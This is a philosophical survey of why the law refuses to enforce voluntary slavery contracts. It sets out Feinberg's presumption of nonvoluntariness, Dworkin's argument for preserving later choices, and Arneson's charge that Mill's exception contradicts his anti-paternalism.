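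Suppose that 101 people pass the tests and one of them is too ill to consent. A ban is unfair to the other hundred but saves that one, so by Feinberg's ratio it is the better policy. If 1,001 people pass and only one is ill, the ban is unfair to a thousand people to save one, and the ratio no longer settles the question. The tests would therefore have to be right about more than 99 per cent of the people they approve before Feinberg's argument stopped supporting the ban. It is not clear that any existing test of a person's state of mind is that accurate. However, Feinberg does not estimate how often the tests would fail, and he introduces the figure of a hundred with "say", which shows that it is only an illustration.

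His other premise is that "a good many" people would be wrongly enslaved however strict the tests were. This fits badly with his remark, in the same paragraph, that the total number of contracts would be very small. But his argument depends on the proportion of approved sellers who did not truly consent, rather than the number, and this proportion could be high even if only a dozen people applied.

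On Feinberg's view, then, the state presumes that no one truly consents to slavery because it cannot tell who does. This is a more modest conclusion than the claim that no one truly consents. A competent seller loses his contract too, but the rule is hardly paternalistic toward him, since its purpose is to protect the liberty of confused sellers.

### Personal sovereignty and Mill's argument

Feinberg rejects the simpler defense of the ban, which Mill seems to offer, that the law should protect a person's future freedom. He rejects it because he believes in personal sovereignty, the right of a competent adult to decide matters within his own domain, wisely or not.

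In *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, a pair of lectures he later reworked for the book, Feinberg (1983) models this right on the sovereignty of nations. A single foreign fishing boat in a country's waters violates its sovereignty as truly as a squadron of jet fighters over its capital, though less seriously. Likewise, any interference with a person's own domain violates his sovereignty, even if it is trivial or well meant.

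Sovereignty in this sense differs from freedom, by which Feinberg means the range of options actually open to someone. The two can conflict. Suppose rescuers drag a man out of a police state and into a democracy against his will. He now has many more options, but they have overruled his right to decide where to live. Conversely, a person can use his sovereignty to reduce his freedom. Feinberg imagines that the Canadian Parliament votes unanimously to join the United States, but other countries prevent this with threats. Canada could reasonably complain that they had violated its sovereignty, even though they had preserved its independence. A person prevented from giving up his own independence could make the same complaint. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Arneson writes that Feinberg makes the present self the "rightful caretaker" of the future self's interests.

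Feinberg therefore thinks that Mill's argument, on its most natural reading, would justify too many prohibitions. If the law may override a voluntary choice to preserve someone's future freedom, it would also have to forbid suicide and euthanasia, because death ends all freedom. It might also have to forbid cigarettes and fried food, an example Feinberg credits to Arneson, because they shorten the life in which a person could be free. Yet the argument might not justify forbidding every sale into slavery. A kind master could allow a slave more real options than the slave had when he was poor and free, although the master could withdraw them whenever he liked.

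In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg says that Mill should have opposed hard paternalism without exception and found other reasons for refusing to enforce slavery contracts. One reason Feinberg suggests, as a replacement for Mill's argument, is the presumption that people do not enter such contracts voluntarily.

Although Feinberg takes sovereignty so seriously, he would let the state be unfair to a hundred competent people for the sake of one. His 1983 lectures suggest a justification. He says there that only another nation's sovereignty can be weighed against a nation's sovereignty. A person who becomes a slave without truly consenting has lost his own sovereignty completely, so the hundred-to-one judgment weighs the sovereignty of the hundred against his sovereignty rather than his comfort.

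### The seller who wants ten million dollars for a good cause

To test his view, Feinberg asks why anyone in his right mind would want to be a slave. Some people might find slavery attractive in itself because they want to atone for a sin, learn humility through the lowest possible status, or devote themselves entirely to another person. Feinberg thinks a court should check such motives carefully, but that it would be dogmatic to assume none could be genuine. They seem no crazier to him than a hermit's decision to live in the desert and wear sackcloth.

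Such a person hardly needs a contract, however. He can obey his master for as long as he wants, and if he changes his mind he will be glad that no court can force him back. The master has paid nothing, so he has no investment for the law to protect.

The harder case is someone who wants the payment. Feinberg imagines a benevolent person who agrees to become a slave for ten million dollars. He might want to provide for a sickly widow's children, or to give a huge sum to medical research or a political cause. The buyer must pay in advance, and probably to a third party, since a slave would have no right to sue an owner who broke his promise. The seller is neither a masochist nor tormented by guilt. He has no wish to be a slave, but he thinks the good he can do is worth the risk. Feinberg asks whether this is any stranger than risking one's life to race motorcycles or climb mountains.

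None of the five kinds of defect need apply to this seller. He may be sane, well informed and under no pressure, and he may have thought about the sale for years. His choice is very unusual, but he can explain it in a sentence. A tribunal like John Doe's could well find that his consent is genuine. Under the conclusive presumption the law refuses him anyway, so he is one of the hundred people it refuses wrongly. He probably loses the ten million dollars as a result, since few buyers would pay that much for a slave who could walk out the next morning.

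Feinberg has a better answer to this seller, based on what enforcement would involve. He thinks the contract's only purpose is to protect the buyer if the slave later changes his mind. To do that, the state would have to bring runaways back in irons, help organise manhunts, and prosecute people who encouraged a slave to escape or hid him afterwards. This would be a demoralising public spectacle and would harm the interests of many people who never signed anything. The argument works even if a court is certain that the seller consented, and it appeals to the interests of others, which Mill allows.

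Feinberg is less impressed by the suggestion, which he takes from Arneson, that slavery contracts are like loans at extortionate interest because the weaker party has little real choice. He agrees that this could apply to starving people who sell themselves for bread. He also notes that in times of anarchy, such as after the fall of the Roman Empire, people have accepted servitude in return for a powerful lord's protection. But he doubts that lack of choice realistically explains the ban in the modern United States, and the most convincing voluntary slaves he can imagine are idealists who are offered millions of dollars.

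### What a slave cannot give away

Feinberg holds that personal sovereignty allows a seller to give up his own freedom, and even his right to govern himself, but not other people's rights. Suppose a slaveholder orders his voluntary slave to murder an innocent stranger. The slave has a duty not to kill the stranger, which corresponds to the stranger's right not to be killed. The slave cannot give up this duty, because that would mean giving up a right that belongs to the stranger.

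A person who gives up control over his life by selling himself into slavery is still accountable for what he does. He cannot escape blame by saying that he was merely his owner's instrument. Feinberg compares this excuse to that of a subordinate who commits an atrocity and says he was only obeying orders.

This limit means that an owner could not acquire total control, because some of what he might want to command was never the seller's to offer. It does not make every slavery contract void. The seller could still give up his labour, his comfort and his freedom to leave, and the argument about murder would not excuse him from ordinary work.

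### Public cost and exploitation

Feinberg briefly mentions two other reasons for refusing to enforce slavery contracts. One adapts a nineteenth-century argument against letting people risk destitution. If society lets people ruin themselves, it must either pay to rescue them or learn to watch them suffer, which would make the whole nation more callous. Society would face the same choice if a slave regretted his bargain and begged for help. Feinberg thinks Mill could accept this argument because it appeals to harm to others.

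The other reason is that owning a human being is wrong, even a willing one, and that the law should not help anyone exploit another person's weakness or recklessness. Feinberg classifies this as legal moralism, the view that the law may forbid conduct because it is immoral, whether or not it wrongs anyone. A follower of Mill cannot use this argument, and Feinberg suspects that it may not survive close examination. But unlike his other arguments, it would count against the benevolent seller's contract even if the tests of consent were perfect and enforcing the contract cost the public nothing.

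## Gerald Dworkin: protecting later choices

Feinberg's presumption is unfair to the benevolent seller, whose consent is as good as anyone's. Dworkin's reason for refusing the contract does apply to him. A slave can no longer choose how to live, and Dworkin thinks the law may protect a person's power to choose later, even from his own free choice now. This argument doesn't depend on doubting the seller's consent, although consent plays such a large part in Dworkin's general theory of paternalism that readers could easily mistake him for a soft paternalist.

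### Two arguments in Mill

Dworkin begins his 1972 essay *Paternalism* by asking why Mill rejects paternalism so absolutely when he usually allows exceptions to moral rules. In *Utilitarianism*, for example, Mill accepts that one may withhold a fact to save someone from a great and undeserved evil. He also allows government interference in the economy, requiring only that those who recommend it make a strong case.

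Dworkin finds two arguments in *On Liberty*, one of which concerns results. Restraint is an evil, so anyone who proposes it must justify it. If the conduct affects nobody else, the only justification is the person's own good. But compulsion either does him no good or does more harm than good, because he knows his own feelings and circumstances far better than officials do and cares more about his own interests.

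This argument supports a presumption against paternalism but not an absolute ban, since officials might sometimes know better. Dworkin quotes two critics who doubted even the presumption. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen complained that Mill had not proved that most adults know and pursue their own interests so well that compulsion could never help them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that Mill gave ordinary people the psychology of a middle-aged man whose desires are fairly settled. Dworkin thinks that stopping a man from selling himself into slavery, taking heroin or driving without a seat belt may be a lesser evil than letting him do it.

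The other argument is about the value of choosing for oneself. Mill says that a person's way of living is best "because it is his own mode", whether or not it is the best in itself. Dworkin takes him to mean that coercing an adult for his own good is objectionable, even if it leaves him better off, because it denies his standing as an independent person. This would explain why Mill opposes such coercion so absolutely. Dworkin offers the slavery passage as further evidence that Mill reasoned this way.

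### What Dworkin concedes about the seller

Dworkin thinks part of Mill's argument about slavery is wrong. He agrees with Mill that a slave's later behaviour is no evidence that slavery suits him. But the law restricts the sale, not the later behaviour, and Dworkin says the seller chooses freely and "may be correct" in thinking the contract serves his interests best. He also accuses Mill of "fudging" the meaning of freedom when Mill says that being allowed to alienate one's freedom is not freedom.

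Dworkin's main reason for refusing the contract is that the seller should remain free to make other choices later. A soft paternalist needs some defect in the seller's decision, such as ignorance or pressure, but Dworkin is willing to assume that there is none. He also does not claim to know better than the seller what would make the seller's life go well.

Suppose a man sells himself at thirty and five years later wants to marry, change his religion or move to another town. If the courts will not enforce the contract, he can still do these things. Dworkin's argument applies even if the man has no such wishes on the day of the sale and never develops them, because it concerns what he will be able to choose rather than what he is likely to want.

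Dworkin draws from the case the principle that paternalism is justified only "to preserve a wider range of freedom" for the person whose liberty it restricts. He calls the principle very narrow and leaves open how far one could extend it.

He also declines to treat such rules as protection against other people. The ban on slavery contracts restricts buyers as well as sellers, although its purpose is to protect sellers. Dworkin calls this kind of rule impure paternalism. He distinguishes it from a rule that stops a factory from polluting, because the factory's neighbours cannot avoid the smoke just by choosing to, whereas a willing customer has to cooperate in his own injury. He thinks it would be "hypocritical in practice" to pretend that the two cases are alike. This argument works for a seller who is about to sign, but less well for the person Ten was concerned with, a slave who has changed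 his mind and can no longer avoid the harm.

### Odysseus and consent in advance

Dworkin does not think that preserving freedom explains every acceptable case of paternalism, so he looks for a broader test. He begins with children, whom parents may restrain because children cannot yet make fully rational decisions. He describes a parent's interference as a wager that the child will later recognise its wisdom.

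The wager is less secure than it looks because, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out, an intervention may itself produce the later approval. Parents shape their children's values, so a child might grow up to be grateful for either of two opposite upbringings, and his gratitude would not show which was right.

Some philosophers have extended the same idea to adults, arguing that someone who restrains a foolish man is doing what the man himself would do if he were fully rational, and so is not really opposing his will. Dworkin rejects this argument and sees nothing to gain from hiding "the real nature of the interferences with liberty". He therefore disagrees with anyone who defends the ban on slavery contracts by saying that it respects what the seller really wants. On Dworkin's account, the seller may really want to sell himself, and the law overrides that wish.

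Dworkin still believes that consent is the only acceptable way to limit paternalism. His clearest example is Odysseus, who knows that the Sirens' song will enchant him. He orders his men to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he later asks them to set him free. When he does ask, they may refuse, even if he says he has changed his mind, because he gave the order to guard against that change of mind.

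A slave buyer could also use the example, saying that he, like Odysseus's crew, is only following a man's earlier instruction to ignore his later objections. But Odysseus gives up his freedom only until the ship has passed the Sirens, to protect himself from a danger he can name, and his crew gain nothing by keeping him tied up. The seller gives up his freedom permanently, to someone who profits from it, and his later objections may come from experience rather than enchantment. Dworkin's principle also separates the two cases, since the ropes preserve Odysseus's later choices and the slavery contract ends the seller's.

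### Insurance against one's own failings

Unlike Odysseus, who asked his men to restrain him, most people have never asked the state to make them wear seat belts, so Dworkin considers what people would agree to if they were fully rational. Everyone knows they are sometimes ignorant, weak-willed or confused, so Dworkin thinks it would be prudent to take out "social insurance policies" by giving the government limited power to protect people from their own mistakes. Since nobody can list all the mistakes in advance, this is close to signing a blank cheque, and the power needs careful limits.

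Dworkin describes three overlapping classes of decision that such a policy might cover. One consists of far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible decisions, such as taking addictive drugs or doing things that destroy one's mental or physical capacities. Irreversibility alone is not enough. A person who learns chess may find it hard to give up, but the game will not endanger his whole way of life. Dworkin suggests that even heroin might not qualify if addicts could easily get a cheap and adequate supply and carry on with their normal plans.

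Another class consists of decisions people make under extreme psychological or social pressure. Dworkin's main example is suicide, which he thinks people usually attempt when they are not thinking clearly and calmly.

The remaining class consists of decisions whose dangers a person does not understand or appreciate. Dworkin imagines three smokers. The first does not know that smoking one to two packs a day shortens life expectancy by 6.2 years (Dworkin's figure), and he needs only information. The second knows this and wants to stop but lacks the willpower, so compulsion would help him do what he already wants. The third also knows the facts but gives them too little weight, because the danger is remote and the pleasure immediate. Dworkin accepts that compulsion would in one sense impose a good on this man, but in another sense it would not if weighing the danger and the pleasure accurately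 would lead him to give up smoking.

In Dworkin's theory, doubts about voluntariness arise from the suicidal person's despair and the smokers' ignorance, weakness and wishful thinking. Slavery most naturally belongs in the class of irreversible decisions, which need not raise such doubts. A starving seller might also be under extreme pressure, and a naive one might not appreciate what it is like to have an owner. The benevolent seller has neither problem, but his decision is still irreversible.

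Most people would plausibly accept insurance against selling themselves. They never expect to want to do it, so they give up very little and gain protection against a moment of despair or folly. The policy burdens the rare person who wants to sell himself for a good reason. He can object that he never agreed to it and that, knowing his own values, he would have refused it.

Green (2010), in *Dworkin on paternalism*, takes Dworkin's view to be that interference is acceptable if those affected would accept it when thinking clearly. But the fact that people would consent does not mean that they have. The notes from MIT OpenCourseWare raise the question of why, if it is enough that consent would be rational, the same reasoning could not justify much more extensive interference. Dworkin warns of a related danger, that people who argue about what a rational person would accept may really be arguing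 about their own values. For example, an ascetic and a banker could agree on every fact about the ten-million-dollar sale and still disagree about whether a rational person would want insurance against it.

### Limits on the authorities

Dworkin expects lawmakers to be ignorant, stupid or ill-willed at times, and cites the history of American drug laws as an example. He therefore proposes two restrictions on their power.

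Dworkin places a heavy burden of proof on the authorities. They have to raise the issue themselves and show exactly what harm they want to prevent and how likely it is. A drug manufacturer has to give evidence that a new medicine is safe, but no citizen should have to show that his self-regarding conduct is harmless or good for him. Dworkin adapts a saying about criminal trials, writing that it is better that two men ruin themselves than that one man unjustly lose his liberty.

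The authorities can easily meet this burden for a slavery contract if the harm is the loss of later choices, because an enforceable contract is certain to cause it. If the harm is misery, they would need evidence about the particular master and slave, and some slaves might turn out to be content.

Dworkin also requires the state to use the least restrictive alternative. If society can achieve its purpose without restricting liberty, it must do so, even at great expense or inconvenience. Warning smokers, for instance, is better than banning cigarettes if warnings work.

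The rule's implications for slavery depend on the purpose of the ban. For Dworkin, the purpose is to preserve the seller's later choices. No test of the seller's state of mind can do that once he has become a slave, but refusing to enforce the contract does, and it punishes nobody. If the purpose were instead to protect people who had not truly consented, society would have to look for reliable tests of consent, however expensive, and let those who passed sell themselves.

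### Why delay suicide but refuse slavery?

Dworkin's two tests seem to lead to different conclusions about suicide. The principle he draws from the slavery contract seems to support a permanent ban, as Mill's argument does on Feinberg's reading. But his other test is what rational people would agree to, and he sees no reason for them to accept an absolute ban.

Dworkin thinks people would accept a waiting period before suicide, like the one couples had to complete before a divorce. Since anyone can suffer temporary fear or depression, it would be prudent to delay a decision that cannot be reversed. He also imagines a more far-fetched arrangement, a Suicide Board made up of a psychologist and a member chosen by the applicant. The board would have to meet the applicant and talk with him, but he would not need its approval. If no practical arrangement could be found, Dworkin thinks there might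 have to be no restriction at all.

A person who still wants to die after the waiting period may therefore go ahead, but a seller who still wants to be a slave after a waiting period cannot get a court to enforce his contract. Dworkin does not explain the difference. The bioethicist Richard Doerflinger, unlike Dworkin, treats the two cases alike. *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?* (Sneddon, 2001) reports his argument that society should refuse to assist suicide for the same reason that it forbids people to sell themselves, because safeguarding freedom itself sometimes requires limiting particular choices.

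The best defence of Dworkin is probably that a permanent ban on suicide would be a heavier burden than a ban on slavery contracts. It could force someone to go on living in great pain. The benevolent seller loses the money he would have been paid, which matters to him, but he keeps his liberty and can raise money in other ways. A rational person buying insurance would take this difference into account. If so, however, the ban on slavery contracts depends on weighing harms and benefits as well as on the value of preserving freedom.

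### Cigarettes and fried food

The best-known objection to Dworkin's principle is that it would also justify banning cigarettes and fried food. Feinberg, following Arneson, raised this objection against Mill. If the state may restrict a person's liberty now to give him more over his lifetime, it seems free to control his diet too. Feinberg feared that this reasoning would lead to a "Spartan regime" of enforced health.

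One reply is that Dworkin says paternalism is justified only if it preserves a wider range of freedom, not that it is justified whenever it does so. The state might have other reasons to leave fried food alone. This reply is logically correct, but if preserving freedom is not always enough to justify a ban, it does not by itself justify refusing to enforce slavery contracts, and Dworkin needs to say what else does.

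A defender could instead appeal to the size of the loss, since a slave loses all his freedom while a smoker loses a few years at the end of his life. But a man of eighty who sells himself might have only six years left, about as many as Dworkin's smoker loses. The case against enforcing his contract still seems stronger than the case against letting the smoker smoke.

A more promising reply compares how the smoker and the slave live. The smoker makes his own decisions until he dies, and he may decide to quit, whereas the slave has to go on living after he loses control of his life. This reply explains why eating fried food differs from selling oneself into slavery, and why Mill cared so much about whether people could leave their situation. It is weaker for strongly addictive drugs, as Dworkin would accept. It also shifts the argument from how much freedom a person has over his lifetime to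 the importance of never living without it.

In a related correction, Sneddon argues that Dworkin mistakes freedom for the central value, when freedom matters because it serves autonomy. He distinguishes "shallow autonomy", which is making particular choices autonomously, from "deep autonomy", which is being a self-governing person, and he holds that the law may sometimes limit shallow autonomy to protect deep autonomy. A man who eats badly still governs himself, so this view need not justify restricting his diet. But it does not bring the ban any closer to soft paternalism, since the law would still overrule a choice that the seller had made autonomously.

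Someone might also weigh freedoms by their importance to the person who has them. A man who loves fried food may lose more by giving it up than he would gain from a few extra years of life without it. Arneson replies that this threatens to turn the principle into a rule for satisfying people's preferences. A seller who cares more about medical research than about his own future could then say that the sale gives him more of what matters to him.

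Dworkin could give a better answer from his insurance test. He would not let the state ban every dangerous activity, because people are entitled to take some risks, even very great ones. He compares how much a restriction interferes with an activity with how much the activity matters in the person's life. A seat belt is a trivial burden that leaves the driver free to drive, whereas a ban on mountaineering could take away something central to a climber's idea of who he is. By this standard, a ban on fried food would be a heavy burden for a modest gain in health. The answer is convincing, but it depends mostly on what rational people would accept and little on the bare principle of preserving freedom.

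### Dworkin's later writings

Dworkin returned to the subject in *Paternalism: Some Second Thoughts*, a chapter of his 1988 book *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy*. He says he had defined paternalism as interference with liberty because he was interested in the limits of state coercion. He now wants a broader definition, because a doctor who lies to a dying patient acts paternalistically without using force. He also lists refusing to enforce contracts among the state's other ways of influencing people. On this broader view, the rule against slavery contracts can be paternalistic even if it coerces nobody.

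Dworkin's later account of autonomy matters more for the seller. In *Personal Autonomy*, Vice (1999) quotes his definition from the same book: autonomy is a "second-order capacity to reflect critically" on one's desires and to accept or change them. For example, a smoker might want a cigarette but wish he didn't. He exercises this capacity when he asks himself which desire he wants to act on.

On this account, autonomy does not rule out chosen slavery. A man could reflect on his desires and conclude that he wants to live under another person's orders. As Vice says, Dworkin's account is purely formal, meaning it sets no limit on what an autonomous person may value. A slave could even remain autonomous in this sense, since he could keep reflecting on his desires while obeying commands, unless his owner drugged or brainwashed him.

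Vice thinks the definition of autonomy is too weak, because someone might be able to reflect and yet have no real control over her life if other people prevent it. Vice's example is Isabel Archer, the heroine of Henry James's novel *The Portrait of a Lady*. Vice would also require an autonomous person to be able to act on the results of her reflection. A slave cannot do this, so with the added condition one could again object to slavery on grounds of autonomy. Without it, Dworkin's 1972 argument has to rest on the seller's liberty of action, and he would need to explain why that liberty matters more than the seller's own considered choice.

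In his Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Dworkin discusses the idea of restricting autonomy in the short run to advance it in the long run, which he calls "essentially Mill's argument" against slavery contracts. He presents it as one of several reasons a defender of paternalism might give, without endorsing it. He also discusses the view that paternalism is justified when everyone would agree to it if they had suitable knowledge and motives. He says people might agree only to soft paternalism, but they might also agree to compulsory seat belts because they know they give too little weight to future benefits.

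### Where Dworkin is soft and where he is hard

One simple way to classify Dworkin's proposals is by whether the restriction ends once a person shows that he is informed, calm and sure of what he wants. The waiting period before suicide does, so it is soft paternalism. So is detaining a man who is about to jump out of a window because he believes he will float upwards, an example Dworkin takes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Giving information to an ignorant smoker hardly counts as paternalism. Helping a smoker who wants to quit is also close to soft paternalism, because he shares the aim of the restriction, but a law against smoking would also restrict many smokers who don't want to quit.

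Dworkin goes further when he discusses seat belts. He imagines a driver who knows the risks but sincerely thinks that fastening the belt is too much trouble. Dworkin is inclined to call this weighing irrational and expects it to conflict with the driver's other plans. He suggests that after a serious accident the driver would admit that the inconvenience had not been so bad. Dworkin admits that he neglects his own belt too, but because he ignores his own calculation. The argument for compelling someone like Dworkin, who fails to act on his own preferences, is stronger than the argument for compelling the driver, whose preferences Dworkin thinks are mistaken. A law that compels them both is hard paternalism towards the driver.

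Dworkin's refusal to enforce slavery contracts is also hard paternalism, though mild. He accepts that the seller may choose freely and judge his interests correctly, yet he would never enforce the contract, however clearly the seller explains his choice.

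## Richard Arneson: the ban contradicts Mill's principle

Dworkin builds his own principle on the slavery passage, whereas Arneson thinks Mill should never have made the exception. In *Mill versus Paternalism*, Arneson argues that Mill's ban on paternalism, on its best interpretation, can answer recent critics and is more appealing than Dworkin's and Feinberg's alternatives. But if nobody may ever restrict a competent adult for his own good, the courts may not stop him from selling himself for that reason.

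### What contradicts what

In *Antipaternalism and John Stuart Mill*, Hudlin (1985) reports that Arneson thinks Mill contradicts himself by making an exception for slavery contracts in the fifth chapter of *On Liberty* after setting out an absolute ban on paternalism in the first. Arneson's solution is to ignore the exception.

Arneson makes a different complaint against Dworkin and Feinberg, that they reject or weaken Mill's principle. He takes Dworkin to conclude, roughly, that the state may restrict people's liberty to make them better able to lead rationally ordered lives. Arneson would rather give up Mill's paragraph on selling oneself into slavery than accept that conclusion.

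Arneson does not conclude that courts should enforce slavery contracts. He thinks there may be good reasons to refuse that do not involve overruling the seller for his own good. The contradiction is therefore between Mill's principle and Mill's reason for the ban, so someone who accepts Arneson's charge can still support the ban.

### Freedom and autonomy

Arneson distinguishes freedom from autonomy. A person's freedom is the range of options open to him. He lives autonomously if he is living as he voluntarily chose to, even if that choice left him few options.

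Arneson uses this distinction to explain Mill's tolerance of Mormon polygamy, which Mill discusses one chapter before slavery. Mill describes polygamy as "a riveting of the chains" of one half of the community. In *Personal Sovereignty and Its Boundaries*, a chapter of *Harm to Self*, Feinberg quotes Arneson's comment that a Mormon wife is much like someone who contracts himself into slavery, "except on a smaller scale". She gives up her long-run freedom, but she still lives autonomously if she is living out "a fate she has chosen for herself", and Mill would not have anyone stop her. By the same reasoning, he should have accepted a person's choice to sell himself into slavery.

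Arneson suggests that Mill hesitated about the wives because it is doubtful how voluntarily a woman marries when her society lets her choose only between one form of marriage and spinsterhood.

Feinberg accepts the comparison but objects to the phrase "live autonomously". He says that someone who has given up the right to make further decisions is not living autonomously, though she may be living a life she autonomously chose. He suspects that Arneson would agree. The correction makes it clearer how much the argument depends on a single decision. The slave can claim to be living as he chose only because he once signed the contract, whereas a wife who could leave but stays is still choosing her life.

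The comparison is less damaging to Mill than it appears. Mill would tolerate the Mormon community only if it allowed "perfect freedom of departure" to anyone dissatisfied with its ways, and he remarked that nobody was asking other countries to recognise its marriages. His rule about slavery contracts has similar results, since either party may leave and the courts do not recognise the arrangement. Arneson is right that Mill respected the wife's choice, but Mill did not say the law should hold her to it.

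### Voluntary choices and rational choices

Feinberg also thinks the law should respect voluntary choices, so much of his dispute with Arneson is about which choices are voluntary. Arneson was among the critics of Feinberg's early standard, which required calm, well-informed deliberation. He objected that it confuses voluntary choice with rational choice. An official who applies such a standard can nearly always find some haste or wishful thinking and declare that the choice was never really the person's own. This gives him almost as much power as a hard paternalist, though he need not defend hard paternalism or claim to know what is good for anyone.

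In a passage Feinberg quotes, Arneson says the analysis suggests that an act is to some extent nonvoluntary whenever the person is mistaken about the best means to his goals or, even after careful reflection, "temporarily misidentifies his most important values".

Feinberg denies that a mistake about one's own values makes a choice involuntary, unless the mistake results from something like coercion, incapacity or false information. If a man simply has trouble making up his mind, he is responsible for the mistake. Suppose he sells himself to pay for medical research and realises a year later that he cared more about seeing his children grow up. On Feinberg's view, his choice was unwise but still voluntary, and Arneson agrees.

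Arneson also thinks that an impulsive act can be fully a person's own. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, he describes a driver who decides on impulse to race his car along a windy, foggy road. The driver may be acting in character, and he may approve of being that kind of person even if he crashes. If someone tried to stop him, he might indignantly reply that it is his life and no one else's.

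The objection has less force against *Harm to Self*, where Feinberg no longer expects people to deliberate about everything they do. But he still requires a more fully voluntary choice when the harm is grave and permanent, as it is in slavery. A reckless man who sold himself on a dare would probably fail Feinberg's test, even if he had taken dares all his life and was proud of it, yet it is hard to deny that the choice is his own.

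### Salt, arsenic and the warning sign

Feinberg and Arneson disagree more sharply about mistakes of fact. Feinberg imagines a Mr Roe who asks his doctor for a drug. The doctor refuses, saying it will injure him, and Roe insists that it won't. If Roe is wrong about the medical facts, Feinberg thinks the state may side with the doctor, because Roe has chosen to take a drug he believes is harmless, not to injure himself.

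Arneson replies that an act can be voluntary under one description and nonvoluntary under another. A man who sprinkles arsenic on his dinner, thinking it is salt, voluntarily puts "what I believe to be salt" on his food but does not voluntarily put poison on it. Yet he performs only one act, and others have to decide whether to let him do it. Arneson thinks they must judge whether the act is voluntary overall, and that being nonvoluntary under one description does not make it nonvoluntary overall. Otherwise every act that involves a mistake would lose Mill's protection.

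Feinberg doubts that there is such a thing as "the act as a whole." He sees a continuous stretch of activity that we can describe narrowly, as shaking a bottle, or broadly, as poisoning oneself. The broad description matters here because it includes the harm, and nobody can prevent the poisoning without also preventing the shaking. He adds that he could just as fairly accuse Arneson of believing that no mistake makes an act nonvoluntary. Both need a way to tell which mistakes make an act nonvoluntary and which don't.

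Arneson answers that people have a right to make their own mistakes, and that a mistake is a person's own if he had a fair chance to avoid it. If someone has secretly switched the labels on the salt and the arsenic, the diner had no such chance, so others may stop the diner. The same is true of Mill's walker, who lacks information that he needs and "cannot gain by himself". But if the bridge had a sign marked "unsafe" in letters he could see, Arneson thinks there would be no grounds for stopping him even briefly.

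Feinberg tests Arneson's rule with a walker who reads the sign and starts across the bridge anyway. A policeman calls out to him in case he has not understood it. The walker answers that the warning is a lie, perhaps a capitalist plot, and that he will not believe the bridge is unsafe until it collapses under him. Arneson's rule would let him cross. Feinberg would stop him because, however perverse and paranoid he may be, he has not chosen to fall onto the rocks. Similarly, if a stubborn diner refuses to believe that his meal is poisoned, Feinberg thinks letting him die in agony would be an odd way to respect his autonomy.

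Arneson mainly asks who is responsible for the mistake. Officials can fairly leave a person who has received a clear warning to decide whether to believe it. If they could overrule anyone who disbelieved them, their warnings would soon become orders. Feinberg asks whether the person has chosen the harm, and someone can disbelieve a warning without accepting the danger.

To keep officials from abusing his rule, Feinberg applies it only when the danger is close to certain. He would stop an eccentric inventor from leaping off a tall building with cloth-wrapped iron wings. But he would allow the jump of Dr Brink, who has spent ten years developing plastic wings and debating them with other scientists. Most of those scientists think Brink is wrong, and the odds are heavily against him, but nobody knows for sure. Feinberg also suggests an "equity board" that could grant exemptions to people like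 a biochemist whose own experiments contradict the government's.

Awkwardly for Feinberg, this limit seems to permit some slavery contracts. Suppose a seller has heard that the buyer beats his servants, but dismisses the reports as slander. If the beatings are beyond doubt, Feinberg can say that the seller has not consented to them. But suppose instead that the seller expects to be happy as a slave, and his friends are sure that he will be miserable. They may be right, but they cannot know this as a chemist knows that a powder is arsenic. On Feinberg's own rule, the seller seems entitled to take the chance, because the only certain consequence is that he will lose his right to leave, which he already knows.

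Feinberg's line seems better for cases of immediate and certain death. But the disagreement doesn't affect the case of the benevolent seller, who believes every true warning anyone gives him.

### Does refusing to enforce a contract restrict liberty?

In his 1981 article *Mill, Paternalism, and Slavery*, John Hodson tries to remove the contradiction by denying that the ban interferes with anyone. He argues that the state would need to justify refusing to recognise slavery contracts only if it had a prior obligation to recognise them, and he thinks it has none.

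Hudlin summarises three reasons that Hodson gives. First, a person can still live as a slave in practice without the law's help. Second, American law restricts no one's liberty by not recognising titles such as knight or baron, so refusing to recognise the status of slave does not restrict liberty either. Third, the state is only declining to provide a non-essential service that nobody has a right to.

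Feinberg develops the point by arguing that refusing to recognise the contract takes away no liberty the seller used to have. Without a valid contract, the master may not lock him up, beat him or kill him, but the criminal law already forbade these acts before the seller signed anything. A master would also hardly need to do them to a willing slave.

Hudlin agrees that the state may refuse, but he rejects one of Hodson's reasons. A "slave" who can quit whenever he likes is not really a slave, and a master who dragged him back would be guilty of kidnapping or assault, so the seller cannot become fully a slave without the state's help. Hudlin thinks the seller still has no claim to full slavery in the name of liberty. In most disputes about paternalism, the state offers a benefit and the individual appeals to his liberty. Here the seller appeals to some benefit, such as money for a good cause,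 and the state declines to help restrict his liberty.

This is a good answer to someone who only wants to serve. It is less convincing when the seller wants payment, because he is asking for the power to make a promise that others can rely on. Mill thought that power mattered. Pérez Salazar (2021), in *Mill on Slavery, Property Rights and Paternalism*, quotes his remark in the *Principles of Political Economy* that enforcing people's contracts is a way of "giving effect to their own expressed desire". A title of nobility is a poor comparison because a man can carry out almost any plan without calling himself a baron, but the benevolent seller cannot carry out his plan without the power to make a binding promise.

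Mill was also willing to do more than refuse to enforce slavery contracts. Pérez Salazar cites Mill's 1869 letter to the American reformer Henry George about Chinese labourers who came to the United States under contracts that bound them to particular employers for a fixed term. Mill called such obligations "a form of compulsory labour, that is, slavery". He knew that people kept making these contracts even though they were invalid, and he thought it would help to make entering into them a criminal offence. Hodson's argument cannot justify that proposal, because a criminal penalty restricts liberty. The proposal fits Mill's principle only if the contracts harm other people or the labourers do not really consent.

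### Harm without consent

Feinberg answers that if the seller has not truly consented, the harm principle already protects him from the buyer. One can take this idea further by replacing Mill's test of whether conduct is self-regarding with a principle that allows interference only to prevent harm the victim has not consented to, whether the victim is the person acting or someone else. Under this principle, a boxer could not complain about a fair punch from his opponent, because he consented to the fight. Someone could hold back a walker who doesn't know a bridge is rotten, even though the walker would injure only himself. The revision makes soft paternalism part of the principle, so Mill would no longer need a separate justification for stopping the walker.

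It does not settle the slavery case, however, because a slave may agree when he signs and beg to leave ten years later, and one still has to say which choice counts. Feinberg considers several such conflicts. If a man asks a friend to wake him at five and ignore his protests, the friend should follow the clear-headed request over the sleepy protests. If he made the earlier request in a drugged depression, the later one should prevail. When both are equally voluntary, Feinberg's theory seems to favour the earlier choice, although he says this needs testing against hard cases. On that view, a slave who signed with a clear head is still suffering only what he consented to.

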